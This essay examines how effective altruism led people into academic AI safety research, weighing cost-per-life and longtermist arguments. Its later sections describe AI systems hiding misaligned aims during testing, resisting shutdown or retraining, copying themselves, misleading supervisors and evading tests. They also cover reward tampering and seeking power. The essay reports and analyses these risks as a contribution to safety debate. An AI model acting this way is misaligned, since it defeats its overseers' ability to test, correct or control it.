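# Effective altruism as a motivation for academic AI safety research

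## Effective altruism, AI safety and how the two met

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources, and the community that formed around that project. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is research that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The two have separate origins. A few scientists were worrying about uncontrollable machines in the early decades of computing, before EA existed, and EA began with charity for the world's poorest people. In the 2010s, much of the EA community came to see research on the safety of advanced AI as one of the best uses of a person's career or money, and EA donors began to fund it, including at universities.

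How much of academic AI safety research does effective altruism explain, and if it explains a lot, does that matter when judging the research? A proof's validity doesn't depend on who funded it. But much of the research consists of experiments, and a researcher's motives and funding can affect which experiments she runs and how she interprets ambiguous results.

### Question, answers and community

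People use "effective altruism" to mean three different things, and an argument about its influence on universities easily goes wrong if it switches between them.

Helen Toner, who later sat on the board of the AI company OpenAI, asked people to treat EA as a question rather than a creed. Toner (2014), in *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, put the question as "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?" The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, defines EA more exactly. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, describes it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good with a given unit of resources, and then using the findings to improve the world. Referring to a given unit of resources leaves open how much anyone ought to give. MacAskill did this on purpose, since 80 per cent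 of the community's leaders surveyed in 2015 wanted no requirement of sacrifice in the definition.

The question still carries assumptions. Anyone who asks it has to accept that a vaccine, a school and a piece of computer science can be compared on one scale. MacAskill also adopts the working assumption that good means wellbeing and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. When a reader commented on Toner's post that the question brings a whole method with it, including impartiality, Toner agreed that she would add this if she wrote the post again.

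Richard Chappell, a philosopher who defends EA, named the three main answers to its question for an AFP report that ran in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, in autumn 2026. They were global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which he called the most controversial. AI safety belongs under the last. Toner regarded all such causes as best guesses that should change with the evidence. On her view, a person could reject every one of them and still be asking the question.

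Finally, EA is a fairly small community of people, organisations, conferences, web forums and donors. *History of effective altruism*, published on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, cites an estimate for 2019 of about 2,300 highly engaged members and between 4,700 and 10,000 members in all.

Researchers often share one part of effective altruism without the others. A professor may believe that advanced AI is dangerous, as many effective altruists do, without ever having weighed it against malaria. A doctoral student may seriously ask how to do the most good and decide to work on vaccines. A laboratory may take a grant from the movement's donors although nobody in it cares about that question or the movement's typical answers.

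### The roots in charity

Much of this grew from an argument about famine. In 1971 poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees, and rich countries were sending a fraction of what it would cost to keep them alive. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer thought this indefensible. His *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) argues from the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy.

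Most readers will grant that much. Singer then pointed out how little the principle cares about circumstances. It makes no difference whether the child is ten yards away or ten thousand miles away, and no difference whether one person could help or millions could. Giving to famine relief therefore stops being generosity, which one may take or leave, and becomes a duty. (Singer thought that even a weaker principle, on which we need only give up things of no moral significance, would change our lives beyond recognition.)

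EA kept Singer's impartiality but made his strict moral demands optional. Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, tried presenting the pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity. According to MacAskill, presenting it as an opportunity persuaded far more people. Still, 56.5 per cent of the 1,843 members who chose to answer a 2017 survey described EA as a duty or obligation.

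Singer had said much less about which charity deserved the money. In 2007 two young men in finance, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs to find out. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they belonged to a group of eight friends who had tried to choose charities in their spare time. The group found that useful information about what worked was rarely public, and private foundations refused to share theirs. With $300,000 from former coworkers, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the ones that do the most per dollar. In November 2009, MacAskill and his fellow Oxford philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which by its own count had 64 members and $21 million in pledges within a year. The name "effective altruism" came from a vote by seventeen people on 3 December 2011, held to name the umbrella organisation that would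 become the Centre for Effective Altruism.

### AI safety and the people who study it

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes both testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a dangerous chemical and studying hiring software that discriminates against women. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most people in the field would agree with the definition if asked, but they find that many of the same people talk and act as if the field were almost entirely about catastrophes from future systems.

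The difference extends to law. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the 2022 White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which safety includes protection from discrimination and bias, with SB 1047, a California bill mainly about mass casualties and large financial damage. A system could meet the standards of either document while failing those of the other.

How broadly AI safety is defined also changes how large EA looks. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a news outlet whose main funder is an EA-linked foundation, describes the EA community as dominant in the field. But the article defines the field by worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. EA's share is smaller if the field also includes the many researchers who study bias or privacy, a good number of whom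 come from the rival tradition of AI ethics. The broad meaning is the sensible default, as long as one notices when a source is using the narrow one.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. A well-aligned system can still be unsafe, for instance if it helps a user poison a reservoir.

A strategic AI system chooses its actions based on how it expects people or other AI systems to respond. For example, a program negotiating a customer's phone bill might open with an offer lower than the price it expects to get, because it predicts that the company's agent will meet it halfway. A program that forecasts rain doesn't need to do this, because its forecasts don't affect the weather. Within EA, concern about AI centres on strategic systems because the people whose responses they predict may include those who are supposed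 to supervise them.

An academic researcher is a professor, postdoc or graduate student who does research at a university. Employees of AI companies, independent nonprofits and policy groups are not academic researchers, even when they write papers with people who are. This definition excludes a lot of safety research. According to Transformer, companies and nonprofits do a growing share of it, with more computing power and speed than a university can manage.

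### How AI became a cause

Worry about machines escaping control is older than EA. In a 1960 essay that Wang quotes, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines came nearer to dominance as they grew more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level. Five years later the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines than people could, so the first one would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Neither warning started a field of research at the time.

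The work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer without a university post, came closer. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opened in 2000 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*. The institute first wanted to build superhuman AI, believing that it would solve humanity's other problems. Only later did Yudkowsky turn to preventing the harm such a machine might do. But the institute's early appeal to donors already resembled effective altruism's arguments. In 2002, nine years before effective altruism had a name, it asked them: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Gleiberman (2023) quotes this line in *Effective Altruism*, a hostile account which treats EA as a respectable front for transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go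 beyond human limits. Whether or not that verdict is right, the appeal shows that the argument about doing the most good per dollar reached AI independently of the effective altruism movement.

Yudkowsky's readers gathered on two group blogs, Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong, and became the rationalist community. Outsiders often confuse it with EA, and the two share many members and a concern about AI. But rationalists came together over how to think clearly, with Yudkowsky's fears about AI prominent from early on, while EAs were interested in how to do good, and many of them arrived at AI by comparing causes. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent alignment researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his very long Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. A student who got there that way may never have asked how to do the most good, so the distinction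 matters when explaining a scientist's career.

At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was meanwhile bringing the subject into academia. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argued that the future could hold so many lives that reducing existential risk should come before almost everything else. He went on to direct the university's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord, of the ten per cent pledge, also worked. The philosophers asking people to pay for bednets were thus colleagues of those thinking about extinction, and Ord belonged to both groups.

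Donors took longer to persuade. In 2012 Karnofsky, whose opinion would later influence how a great deal of money was given, publicly rejected the argument that even a minuscule chance of success made the Singularity Institute the best charity. Staff of GiveWell and MIRI attended the first EA Summit in 2013, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) convinced many EAs that AI deserved their attention. By then GiveWell had partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The partnership led to Open Philanthropy, which had made AI safety a priority by 2016. Renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it is the largest EA-linked grantmaker in AI safety. MacAskill's list of the community's achievements for 2016 included both helping to make technical AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning and bednets for 6.5 million children.

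Calling AI safety "mainstream" was generous. Stuart Russell, a well-known computer scientist, founded a centre for it at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016, but David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe".

It is disputed whether effective altruism turned to AI only later. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that the AI agenda was there from the beginning, and that leaders introduced newcomers to charity for the poor first and to the rest afterwards. The paper draws on 4,836 public texts, including one from 2012 in which MacAskill wrote with approval that new members tend to start with poverty or animals and are then often convinced by the arguments about existential risk. This shows that the agenda existed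 by 2012, but not that it was concealed, since MacAskill described it in public. In the community's own first survey, in 2014, 71 per cent supported work on global poverty and 54 per cent supported at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk", which suggests that little was hidden from members. Gleiberman also gave priority to texts by leaders and core members, so the paper is a better guide to them than to the rest of the community.

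Early EAs had liked "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate the income. Around 2015, the leading organisations began to play this down and to favour working on the problems directly. With billionaires now committed, money seemed plentiful and skilled people scarce, especially in AI safety, where much of the work takes deep technical training.

The growth continued until 2022, when, by the EA Forum's figures, 34.3 per cent of EA funding went to existential risk and longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Part of the new money came from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, had a charitable Future Fund. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years for fraud. Projects lost their funding and the movement's reputation was badly damaged,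 but it kept its influence on AI safety. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the network of people and institutions around these ideas as "still going strong" after the crash, and Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, with universities among the recipients.

The connection drew wide public attention in September 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning in a post that AI firms were gambling with people's lives, and the post drew more than 100 million views. That month, members of the Trump administration also began attacking effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the US Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

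## The argument from doing the most good to working on AI safety

Many effective altruists moved from bednets to AI because an argument persuaded them. Written out, it is short:

1. You should use some of your time or money to do as much good as you can.
2. To find where it will do the most good, compare problems by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how far more work would help).
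3. Catastrophe from advanced AI scores high on all three.
4. People with technical training can help most by doing research on how to prevent it.
5. So people with technical training have a strong reason to do AI safety research.

The three criteria in premise 2 multiply together to give the good that one more dollar does. Scale is the good that comes from solving one per cent of a problem, tractability is the percentage of the problem that a one per cent rise in spending would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar raises spending. Neglectedness counts because a dollar is a bigger share of a small budget, so doubling a field's budget halves its neglectedness.

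Holden Karnofsky made the case for premise 3 in 2016, when he explained why Open Philanthropy would spend so much of its senior staff's time on AI. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* attributes the scale of the problem to "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance that it would arrive within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. In the wrong hands it could do almost unlimited damage, and a system pursuing a badly specified goal could do great damage by accident. He didn't think a catastrophic accident was likely, but a small chance was enough for him because he could think of nothing else that was as likely to change the world so much, so soon, for better or worse.

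He also thought the problem was neglected. Few organisations worked on it, most of them had ties to effective altruism, and their staff had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Academic researchers had little incentive to take it up.

He worried most about tractability. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and today's technical work might be useless by then. He changed his mind partly because current methods might still be in use if it came within twenty years, and partly because researchers had described problems they could start on immediately. For example, a program that learns by maximising a reward might one day learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then resist anyone who tries to repair the sensor. Researchers can try to design a learner without this flaw before the dangerous version exists. Even if the early work came to nothing, it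 would bring more technically trained people into the field.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good and has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, makes the current version of the case in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. It argues that people will probably build AI systems with long-term goals, that such systems may seek power over humanity, that they could succeed, that people may build them without enough safeguards, and that work on the problem is neglected and tractable. It calls the argument for extreme risk "strong but not decisive".

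### Counting only people alive now

A price per life makes premise 3 easier to check. Suppose a research project costs $1 million and lowers the chance that everyone dies in the next few decades by one in ten million. About 8 billion people are alive, so in expectation the project saves 800 of them, at $1,250 each. (It will almost certainly save nobody. The 800 is an average over a minute chance of saving everybody.)

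GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists these average costs per life saved for grants made from 2022 to 2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for bednets. So $5,000 is a fair round number for a good health charity. At that price, $1 million saves 200 lives, and the research project matches that if it cuts the risk by one in 40 million. If it cuts the risk by only one in a billion, it saves eight lives in expectation, at $125,000 each, and the money would do far more good if spent on bednets.

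The choice of charity doesn't change the break-even point much. It is a reduction in extinction risk of one in 28 million when the alternative is vitamin A supplements, and one in 44 million when it is bednets. But saving a life through charity may be getting more expensive. GiveWell funds the most cost-effective opportunities first and expects later ones to be less so, and it expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, over twice its 2025 total. If the next life cost $8,000 to save, a reduction of one in 64 million would be enough. On the other hand, these charities mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of extinction.

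Nobody has measured how much a million dollars of research cuts the risk of extinction, and it's hard to see how anybody could. To match the health charities, a million-dollar project would need to cut the risk by one in 40 million. If returns stay constant, $10 billion would need to cut it by one in 4,000, and Coefficient Giving's $205 million for work on advanced AI would need to have cut it by about one in 195,000. It isn't absurd to believe that it did, but that's a judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously.

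They differ first about how much risk there is to cut. As 80,000 Hours reports, Joe Carlsmith, who had written a long report on power-seeking AI, asked reviewers in 2021 how likely such systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The answers ran from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. On the lowest answer, our million-dollar project would have to remove half of all the risk there is, which nobody should believe. On Carlsmith's own estimate at the time, 5 per cent, it would have to remove two millionths of it. (An existential catastrophe needn't kill everyone, so these aren't quite probabilities of extinction.)

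Errors in such inputs carry directly into the answer. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) attributed a 0.75 per cent chance of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its estimate had been 25 per cent, 33 times as high. Hazem, who had been using an AI model to find sources, added a correction and left the article up as an example of sceptical assumptions.

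### Adding people who don't exist yet

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that the most important feature of what we do today is its impact on the far future, which begins about a hundred years from now. More exactly, they claim that in the most important decisions, which include choosing a career, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future.

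The view depends on how many people there might be in the future. In one of Greaves and MacAskill's more modest scenarios, humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species. That gives 10,000 centuries with 10 billion lives in each, or 100 trillion lives. If people settle the Milky Way, there would be 10³⁶. Greaves and MacAskill use expected values, so the largest scenarios dominate, and even a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the galaxy adds 10³² lives to the expected total. They think it would be overconfident to rule such scenarios out.

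The modest figure is enough to transform the example:

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 million | Expected living people saved | Cost per living person saved | Cost per life, adding 100 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $1,250 | $0.10 |
| 1 in 40 million | 200 | $5,000 | $0.40 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | $125,000 | $10 |

The one-in-a-billion project was 25 times worse than the charity. Now it is 500 times better.

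There are two arguments, and they can fail for different reasons. If only people alive today count, safety research must be fairly effective, but the argument requires no unusual ethical views. A longtermist can be much more pessimistic about the research, but must accept three other assumptions: that creating future lives, or at least not preventing them, matters on the same scale as saving present ones; that expected values can be trusted even when the probabilities are minute; and that if humanity survives the danger from AI, it will last a very long time.

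### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, challenges the assumption of a long future. His paper *High risk, low reward* responds to people who think both that existential risk is very high this century and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad argues that these beliefs, which seem to support each other, are in tension even if we use expected values and add up everyone's welfare.

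Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the chance of extinction in every century is *r*. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − *r*, through the next as well with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The whole future is worth only four centuries if *r* is 20 per cent, but nearly a thousand centuries if *r* is 0.1 per cent.

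Now suppose somebody removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. Getting through is worth this century plus everything expected after it, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or simply *v*/*r*. So the gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The *r* cancels out, so halving a 20 per cent risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2 per cent risk. Halving the higher risk removes more risk but protects a shorter expected future. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century of human life.

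This changes the last column of the table. With 10 billion lives per century and a constant 20 per cent risk in each, getting through this century is worth five centuries, or 50 billion lives, instead of 100 trillion. The one-in-a-billion project then saves an expected 50 lives at $20,000 each, again more than bednets cost per life saved.

Thorstad tries several ways of restoring the large estimates. Later centuries might be worth more than this one. If value grows linearly over the centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 per cent, is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows quadratically, the cut is worth four and a half times as much as the present century. Today's work might also lower the risk in every century to come, but cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every century is still worth only five-ninths of the present century.

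What does rescue them is a fall in risk later on. Longtermists often say that humanity is living through a "time of perils", an idea they take from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view our technology has outrun our wisdom, and if we survive the next few centuries we'll be much safer. Say the danger lasts *N* centuries at *r* each and then drops for good to a lower level, *s*. The value of removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk becomes

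*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The first term is never more than *fv*. The large values come from the second term, which is the value of a safe future multiplied by the extra chance of reaching it. With *r* at 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 per cent. If it falls to 0.01 per cent instead, the cut is worth 160 centuries. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of one century, because humanity will probably die out before reaching safety.

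The longtermist's case therefore depends on a short period of danger followed by nearly perfect safety. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and finds them all too weak. Growing wisdom might help, but nobody has explained how it would cut risk a thousandfold. Growing wealth might lead societies to spend more on safety, as in an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, but in that model consumption drives the risk, whereas pessimists blame new technology. Settling other planets protects against asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the risk that pessimists fear. A machine that controlled all life on Earth could probably overcome a few Martian colonists too.

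But Thorstad does not address the reason that matters most for AI safety, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils. It could do so, for instance, by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other dangers, as Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence*. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote and sets it aside as too hard to settle in one paper. Anyone who thinks that getting AI right would also bring the later risks under control can accept all of his algebra and still find that reducing AI risk has enormous value. That is a strong belief, though, because the AI would have to keep protecting civilisation for thousands of centuries, whereas ending it would take only one success.

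A longtermist needn't be certain of any of this. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to the most favourable case above still values the cut at 16 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the EA Forum, argues instead that the constant risk may be far below the 0.1 per cent a year that economists sometimes assume. That would lengthen the future, but someone who puts the risk from AI alone at 10 per cent this century can accept it only if she also expects the risk to fall.

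Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, corrects three errors in earlier calculations and again gets values well below the leading estimates. But in *High risk, low reward* he allows that some efforts may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and his algebra doesn't change the $1,250 calculation.

### Long odds and unknown consequences

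Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge payoff. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of something enormous to a near-certainty of something good. Someone who reasons this way could be persuaded to give her savings to any stranger who promised a large enough payoff. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case may depend on how they treat very small probabilities.

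*Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it is overconfident to say that humanity is either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. If he's right, humanity's chance of a long future isn't tiny, though any particular researcher has only a tiny chance of being the one who secures it.

A better reply is that researchers work as part of a field. If a million-dollar project cuts the risk by one in 40 million, $10 billion of such projects cut it by one in 4,000, and governments build flood defences against odds like that. This helps the argument that counts only living people, but it does much less for the longtermist argument, on which a million-dollar project needs to cut the risk by only one in 500 billion to beat the charity. At that rate, even $10 billion of projects would cut the risk by only one in 50 million.

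*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* offers a sanity check. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a great deal of influence over the future. So if your career in AI safety has much less than a one in 10 billion chance of making the difference, you could probably use your share of that influence better elsewhere. The check is lenient, because a career that only just passes it saves 0.8 living people in expectation, as many as a $4,000 donation would.

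A separate worry is that we can foresee hardly any of the effects our actions will have over the centuries, a problem called cluelessness. Often this doesn't matter, because the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out. The problem is harder to dismiss when, as with AI safety, we have particular reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, and no idea how to weigh them. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that publicity about AI risk could turn AI researchers against the subject, and that it could lead to premature regulation, which might drive research underground or abroad. A project could have all of these effects and also prevent a catastrophe.

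Longtermists answer that extinction is unusual in this respect. The effects of most actions fade over time, but extinction is permanent, so an action that makes it less likely has at least one lasting effect whose direction we know. That seems right, but it is hard to find an action that we know makes extinction less likely. Cluelessness is also less of a problem for someone who counts only people alive today, since she needs to forecast decades rather than a million years. She still needs that forecast to judge AI safety work, however, whereas bednets have been tested in trials.

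### People who don't maximise

Premise 1 looks modest because it asks for only some of your resources, but the political theorist Yascha Mounk questioned it when he interviewed MacAskill in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*. Mounk pointed out that people who give to their church or home town may never have been trying to do the most good in the world, so telling them that malaria nets are a better buy misses their purpose. MacAskill accepted that people give for many reasons, but thought that doing the most good should be one of them for anyone comfortably off in a rich country.

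The same is true of research. A mathematician who works on a problem because it's beautiful hasn't miscalculated, and neither has a computer scientist who studies biased hiring software because it harmed people she knows, or because she thinks people who build a technology owe something to those it hurts. Both might set aside part of their time or money for doing the most good and still choose their research on other grounds.

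Greaves and MacAskill try to persuade such people too. They argue, very roughly, that when the stakes are high enough, and helping would neither violate anyone's rights nor require too much sacrifice, any plausible moral theory implies that you should choose one of the best options. But this argument relies on the earlier arithmetic to show that the stakes are high, so it gives no reason to act to someone who doubts the arithmetic. Thorstad also notes that some people think it flatly wrong to take resources away from poverty or racial injustice for the sake of the far future, so the number of future people won't settle the matter for them.

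### Whether research helps

I think the argument is weakest at premise 4, which moves from the size of the problem to one way of working on it.

Safety research can make AI more dangerous by making it more useful. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligent AI would give people, so a system that reliably does what its users want doesn't remove it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which 80,000 Hours lists as a safety technique, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings. Developers use this method on most leading models, and it makes those models easier to control and also easier to sell.

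The possibility of doing harm raises the expected cost of saving a life. Suppose our project has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by one in ten million and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is then one in 50 million, which saves 160 living people at $6,250 each, so the charity saves lives more cheaply. In the LessWrong discussion of *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, one participant expects some people's work to do net harm but adds that everyone disagrees about whose. Another suspects that most safety researchers work on making products safe, which may do little to prevent extinction.

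80,000 Hours recommends advancing technologies that promote safety faster than those that make AI more capable. The advice is sensible but hard to follow when one technique does both. It also makes the choice of project matter more than the choice of field. A proof that a monitoring method works may be very valuable, while a better way of training chatbots may do more harm than good, though researchers would call both AI safety.

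Premise 4 also doesn't imply that the research should happen at a university. A talented graduate could join an AI company or a nonprofit, go into government, or earn a high salary and give it away. Karnofsky allowed that the well-funded laboratories might pursue all the useful lines of work, which would make his foundation's grants unnecessary. The freedom to publish results that a company would rather not see and the chance to train students are good reasons to work at a university, but the argument doesn't include them.

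### Whether the field is still neglected

When Karnofsky wrote, hardly anyone worked on the problem. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents were working on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 400, made up of 300 technical and 100 other workers. Comparing the 1,100 with 80,000 Hours' figure of 300 for 2022 would exaggerate the growth, because that figure is a separate estimate of everyone working on catastrophic AI risk.

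The number of researchers grew from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 2.75 times as many. If nothing else had changed, one more researcher in 2025 would have added only a little over a third as much as one more in 2022. But 80,000 Hours now expects powerful AI sooner than it used to, which raises the scale of the problem and leaves less time to work on it.

The count covers people at organisations that McAleese could identify as doing AI safety, and it misses many academics. A researcher at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley commented that the list showed 10 people there when the centre had about 18, that Chinese groups were largely absent, and that many academics do safety research without using the name. The count is also too high in places. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed as having 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of the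 centre's work was relevant. By my addition, the active university groups on the technical list have about 130 people, a little over a fifth of the total, and the real number is probably higher.

Later guesses are higher still, at around 2,000 people in the LessWrong discussion and "a few thousand" according to 80,000 Hours, though not all of them work on power-seeking AI. Even that is no more than the staff of one conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, which employs between 3,000 and 4,000. AI safety is still a small field for a problem that might kill everyone. But Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard case for longtermism establishes only a minimal version of the view. That case doesn't show that the next thousand researchers will do as much good as the last thousand. A student choosing a thesis now has more reason than one in 2016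 to ask how many people are already working on her question.

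## Why strategic AI systems became the central worry

Anyone who ranks problems by how much is at stake will pay most attention to harms that people can't correct afterwards. People can correct most machine failures. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines an AI system that should supply electricity to two towns but supplies only one during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but engineers would notice the blackout and repair the system or switch it off. Even the contamination from a nuclear accident, which is very hard to clean up, doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

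If a strategic AI system's aims differ from its supervisors', and it predicts that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out, it has a reason to hide those aims. Carlsmith, who wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, therefore concentrates on systems that seek power over people. He finds it much harder to see how any other kind of misbehaving system could do permanent damage before people stopped it.

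### Why testing might not help

Developers train a modern AI system by searching for one that scores well, rather than writing its aims by hand, so it may learn something slightly different from what they intended. Suppose trainers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and every training maze has a green arrow at the exit. A program that seeks green arrows will score as well as one that seeks exits, and the trainers can't tell the two apart until they test a maze with the arrow somewhere else.

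Moving the arrow is an easy test, and the program does nothing to defeat it. A far more capable program might also seek arrows, but understand that its trainers want it to seek exits and will release it only if it does. Its best plan would be to go to the exits until they released it. The trainers would therefore see good behaviour in tests whether or not the program shared their aims. Nick Bostrom called the moment when such a system stops cooperating a "treacherous turn".

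Something similar has happened without any planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria studied evolution using small programs that copied themselves. To stop them from copying too fast, he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying until it was over. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to slip through it some of the time. This happened because his test favoured programs that behaved differently during it. A system able to plan could reach the same result by reasoning.

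Such a system might also resist correction. Whatever it is trying to achieve, it will probably achieve less if people switch it off or give it different aims. It could copy itself, mislead its supervisors, or become so useful that nobody wants to do without it.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's case in *Superintelligence* begins with the possibility that AI might improve so quickly that the first machine far more intelligent than any human would gain enough of a lead to shape the future according to its goals. Many people who worry about AI now doubt this, because progress may be gradual and several developers may have comparable systems at once. Carlsmith gives this scenario less weight than Bostrom did and considers the combined effect of many systems instead.

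Bostrom next argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with any final goal. A program built to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it gets smarter. So we can't assume that a very intelligent machine would be kind. The usual objection, which Carlsmith heard from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that this shows only what is possible, and that in practice the ways people build intelligent machines might tend to give them decent goals.

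Then comes the idea that does most of the work. Whatever a system's final goal is, some intermediate goals will help it get there, such as staying in existence, keeping its final goal unchanged, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. OpenAI saw a simple case when it trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek. It rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but they learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps. (OpenAI wasn't trying to discourage this.)

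An obvious reply is that people also have goals and make plans, and most don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith thinks this is largely because it would be hard. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A better reply is that training could produce systems that never consider seizing power, much as most people never consider murder. Carlsmith allows that this may turn out to be easy, but he worries that the system would have to understand that power was useful to it and consistently ignore this.

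Finally, the treacherous turn is supposed to explain why we wouldn't discover the problem in time. But it requires a system that cares about what happens after its release, keeps pretending throughout training, and is better at hiding its aims than people are at finding them. People will be looking for those aims, and they may learn to read them from the system's internal workings.

### Carlsmith's six premises

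Carlsmith turns these ideas into a step-by-step argument and gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps are true. The argument concerns systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that make plans with a good understanding of what power would let them do.

| Premise, with a deadline of 2070 | Probability | Main reason for doubt |
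|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Forecasts over decades are unreliable, and experts' answers vary with the question |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised tools might do the same work without this kind of planning |
| It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look worth using | 40% | Training may remove most power-seeking, and developers can limit what a system is able to do |
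| Some systems in use will seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents would probably come first and make people careful |
| This will grow until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | $1 trillion is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future that the AI systems made might be a good one |

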